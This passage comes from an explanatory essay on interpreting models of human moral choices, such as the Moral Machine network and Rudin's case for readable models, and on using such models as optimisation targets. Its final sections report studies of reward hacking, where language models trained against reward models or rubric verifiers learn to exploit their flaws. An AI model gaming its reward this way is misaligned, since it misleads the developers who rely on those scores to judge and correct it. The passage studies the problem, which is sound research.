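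A regression on the network's predictions for 20,000 artificial dilemmas measured each character's influence. It estimated how much a character's presence on one side changes the probability of preferring that side, with the sizes of both groups held constant.

| Character | Average effect on probability |
| --- | --- |
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 |
| Baby in a stroller | +0.11 |
| Girl | +0.09 |
| Boy | +0.08 |
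| Man, woman | −0.01 to −0.02 |
| Homeless person | −0.04 |
| Cat | −0.05 |
| Elderly woman | −0.06 |
| Criminal | −0.10 |

These numbers look like moral weights but are harder to interpret. Group size is held constant, so adding one character means leaving another out, and a character with an effect of zero is average rather than worthless. The effects are also averages over one particular mix of dilemmas. The effect for an elderly woman is slightly lower than for a cat, yet 67% of Moral Machine respondents saved an elderly woman who was crossing illegally instead of a cat that was crossing legally. Either the network is wrong about such dilemmas or the averaging hides what it predicts. Testing the network on a choice between an elderly woman and a cat would show which.

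Goel and colleagues also tried to find where in the network each bias arises. They scored each attention head by multiplying the variation in its attention by the strength of that variation's correlation with the bias. The bias against criminals scored highest in the first layer (0.013), and the bias towards humans over animals scored highest in the second (also 0.013). The biases for age and social role were spread over both layers. They infer that the network identifies criminals early and compares humans with animals later.

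The inference is plausible, since Agrawal and colleagues found that a contrast between humans and animals depends on both sides of the dilemma. But a head's attention can correlate with a bias without causing it. Goel and colleagues suggest reducing the bias against criminals by fixing the attention in one first-layer head, but they don't report trying it. Doing so would also test their explanation, because the bias should shrink if that head produces it.

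### Do 45 units implement the moral hierarchy?

Goel and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that they found the units that compute the network's ranking of characters. They first used the network's answers to pairwise comparisons to extract a weight for each character, scaled so that a man's weight is 1. They then added up the weights on each side of real dilemmas.

On 350,000 test dilemmas, the network preferred the side with the higher total 92.1% of the time. But always guessing the side that more often had the higher total would have been right 77.7% of the time, so the extracted weights close about 65% of the gap between that guess and perfect agreement. The weights summarize the network's choices fairly well, but Goel and colleagues don't report how well they predict people's choices. Someone who wants a weights model of people can fit one directly to the data without training a network.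 Extraction is more useful for checking a network that somebody already plans to use.

The next step was to search the block of 256 units in the second layer for a small group that carried the same information. The search selected 45 units. A simple classifier using only their output correctly identified the side with the higher total 95.1% of the time.

Switching off the 45 units lowered the network's agreement with the totals by only 1.2 percentage points. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units had almost no effect, so the 45 do contribute. But if they implemented the ranking, removing them should have pushed agreement down towards the 77.7% baseline, and the network kept about 92% of its advantage over that baseline.

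This is probably because the same information is available elsewhere. A transformer adds each block's output to its input, so information computed in earlier steps can bypass the block. Goel and colleagues have found units that contain the ranking, but the network's choices mostly don't depend on those units. A stronger test would be to copy the 45 units' outputs from one dilemma into another and check whether the network's choice changed to match the first dilemma.

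Their explanations of single predictions are no easier to use. For a choice between three men and three criminals, they divided a relevance score of 1 among the 46 tokens. The criminals received 0.27, which makes sense. But male and female doctors received 0.03 each, although the dilemma contains no doctors, and the token for the men received only 0.01. The network has a token for every kind of character, including absent ones, so it may be responding to the lack of doctors, but that would be a strange reason to give someone who wants to know why it spared the men.

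### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that designers should not rely on a simple model to explain a complicated one when lives or liberty are at stake. The simple model can't always match the complicated one, or the complicated one would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which. By that standard, Goel and colleagues' extracted weights would give the wrong explanation for at least 7.9% of the network's choices.

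A simple model can also match another model's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race, because race had an effect in the linear model even with age and criminal history held constant. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model can give race a weight because it can't represent the nonlinear effects of those two factors, just as the refitted kidney model gave extra weight to years gained because it couldn't use age.

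Rudin instead proposes building models that are readable from the start, and argues that this does not usually reduce accuracy when the inputs are meaningful features. A model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data, while interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. She suggests that regulators could forbid opaque models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least make companies report how well a readable model performs.

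The Moral Machine results mostly support Rudin. Agrawal and colleagues' final weights model was as accurate as their network, so her stricter proposal would rule the network out. But that model has 211 weights, and Rudin cites a limit of about seven items that people can keep in mind at once. She accepts opaque models as a tool during development, which is how Agrawal and colleagues used their network.

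One reply to Rudin is that simple models can mislead too. In Sütfeld and colleagues' driving study, men had a slightly higher value than women (2.12 against 1.79), so the model predicts that 42% of drivers would hit the man if they had to choose. When drivers faced that choice with four seconds to decide, they hit the man in four of the five cases. Five cases are too few to show that the model is wrong, since drivers would hit the man at least four times in five about 10% of the time even if it were right. But the example shows how a simple model could mislead, because the two values come mostly from comparisons with animals, objects and other people, and may not describe a direct choice between a man and a woman.

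Rudin's argument still holds despite this reply, because the argument is about knowing what a model computes. The model uses exactly the values 2.12 and 1.79, so a critic can calculate the 42% and check it against the drivers' choices, even if the weights don't describe how the drivers reasoned.

### When the model becomes the target

A machine can also use a model of people's choices as an objective, by searching for the option with the highest score. This is much riskier than using the model to predict, because the search favours options that the model overrates. For example, the person described earlier cares only whether a kidney patient has any dependents. The weights model fitted to that person's choices adds 0.49 for each dependent, which predicts well for patients with up to two. But a program searching a long waiting list might find a patient with nine, who would get 4.4 points for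 dependents when the person would give 1.0. With explicit weights, a designer could notice the problem and cap the number of dependents counted, whereas a network could contain a similar error without any visible sign.

Most of the evidence about this problem comes from language models. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of replies and use them to train a reward model that scores replies, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to write replies that score highly. The reward model is a shared scorer like those described earlier, but one that takes text as input.

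Reward models that predict human choices well can still differ a lot. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Depending on the model, that meant roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The rankings varied greatly, even between models from the same developer. The models also systematically gave low scores to references to some groups, including Black people and Jews. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful replies may have caused this. If these groups were often mentioned in offensive replies, a model could have learned to penalise the mention itself.

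Training can turn a rare error into a common one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. As *CriticHack* (2026) explains, the best strategy under this penalty has a simple form:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 1% of the original replies have a flaw that the reward model wrongly rewards, scoring them 3 points above the rest. Training raises their share to 17% with β at 1, and to 80% with β at 0.5. Yet a test on the original replies would barely detect the flaw. *CriticHack* reports a similar problem in a reward model that judges robots from images, where the evaluation masked failures in the cases that optimisation makes more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies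 containing apologies.

Explicit criteria don't prevent this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using a readable list of weighted criteria for each question. A second model, the verifier, checked which criteria a reply met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. The reward was therefore a weighted sum of features extracted by a language model, much as in the systems for written dilemmas.

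With a weak verifier, the reward kept rising while ratings from three stronger models levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three stronger models rejected credit that replies had newly earned on a criterion. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. In many of the rejected cases, the reply met only part of the criterion or never stated the required point. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

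Better verification still couldn't make up for criteria missing from the list. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the replies without them preferred the original. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports, for what appears to be the same experiment, that the criteria favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts and the judges without criteria favoured the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded a reply for including something, so the model learned to write longer replies with more claims, which were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Anyone reading the weights before training could have seen that they rewarded inclusion, but predicting how the model would exploit them is harder.

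The damage often appears only after real improvement. In one medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score and a stronger judge's score rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between learned and true reward grows as optimisation gets stronger, and that the problem occurs under several training methods.

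These figures may not carry over to moral dilemmas. A car choosing between two given outcomes has little opportunity to exploit errors in a model, whereas a planner searching thousands of possible manoeuvres has much more. One remedy is to collect people's judgements of the options the search selects, then retrain the model on those judgements. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated retraining reduced the problem but never eliminated it, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.
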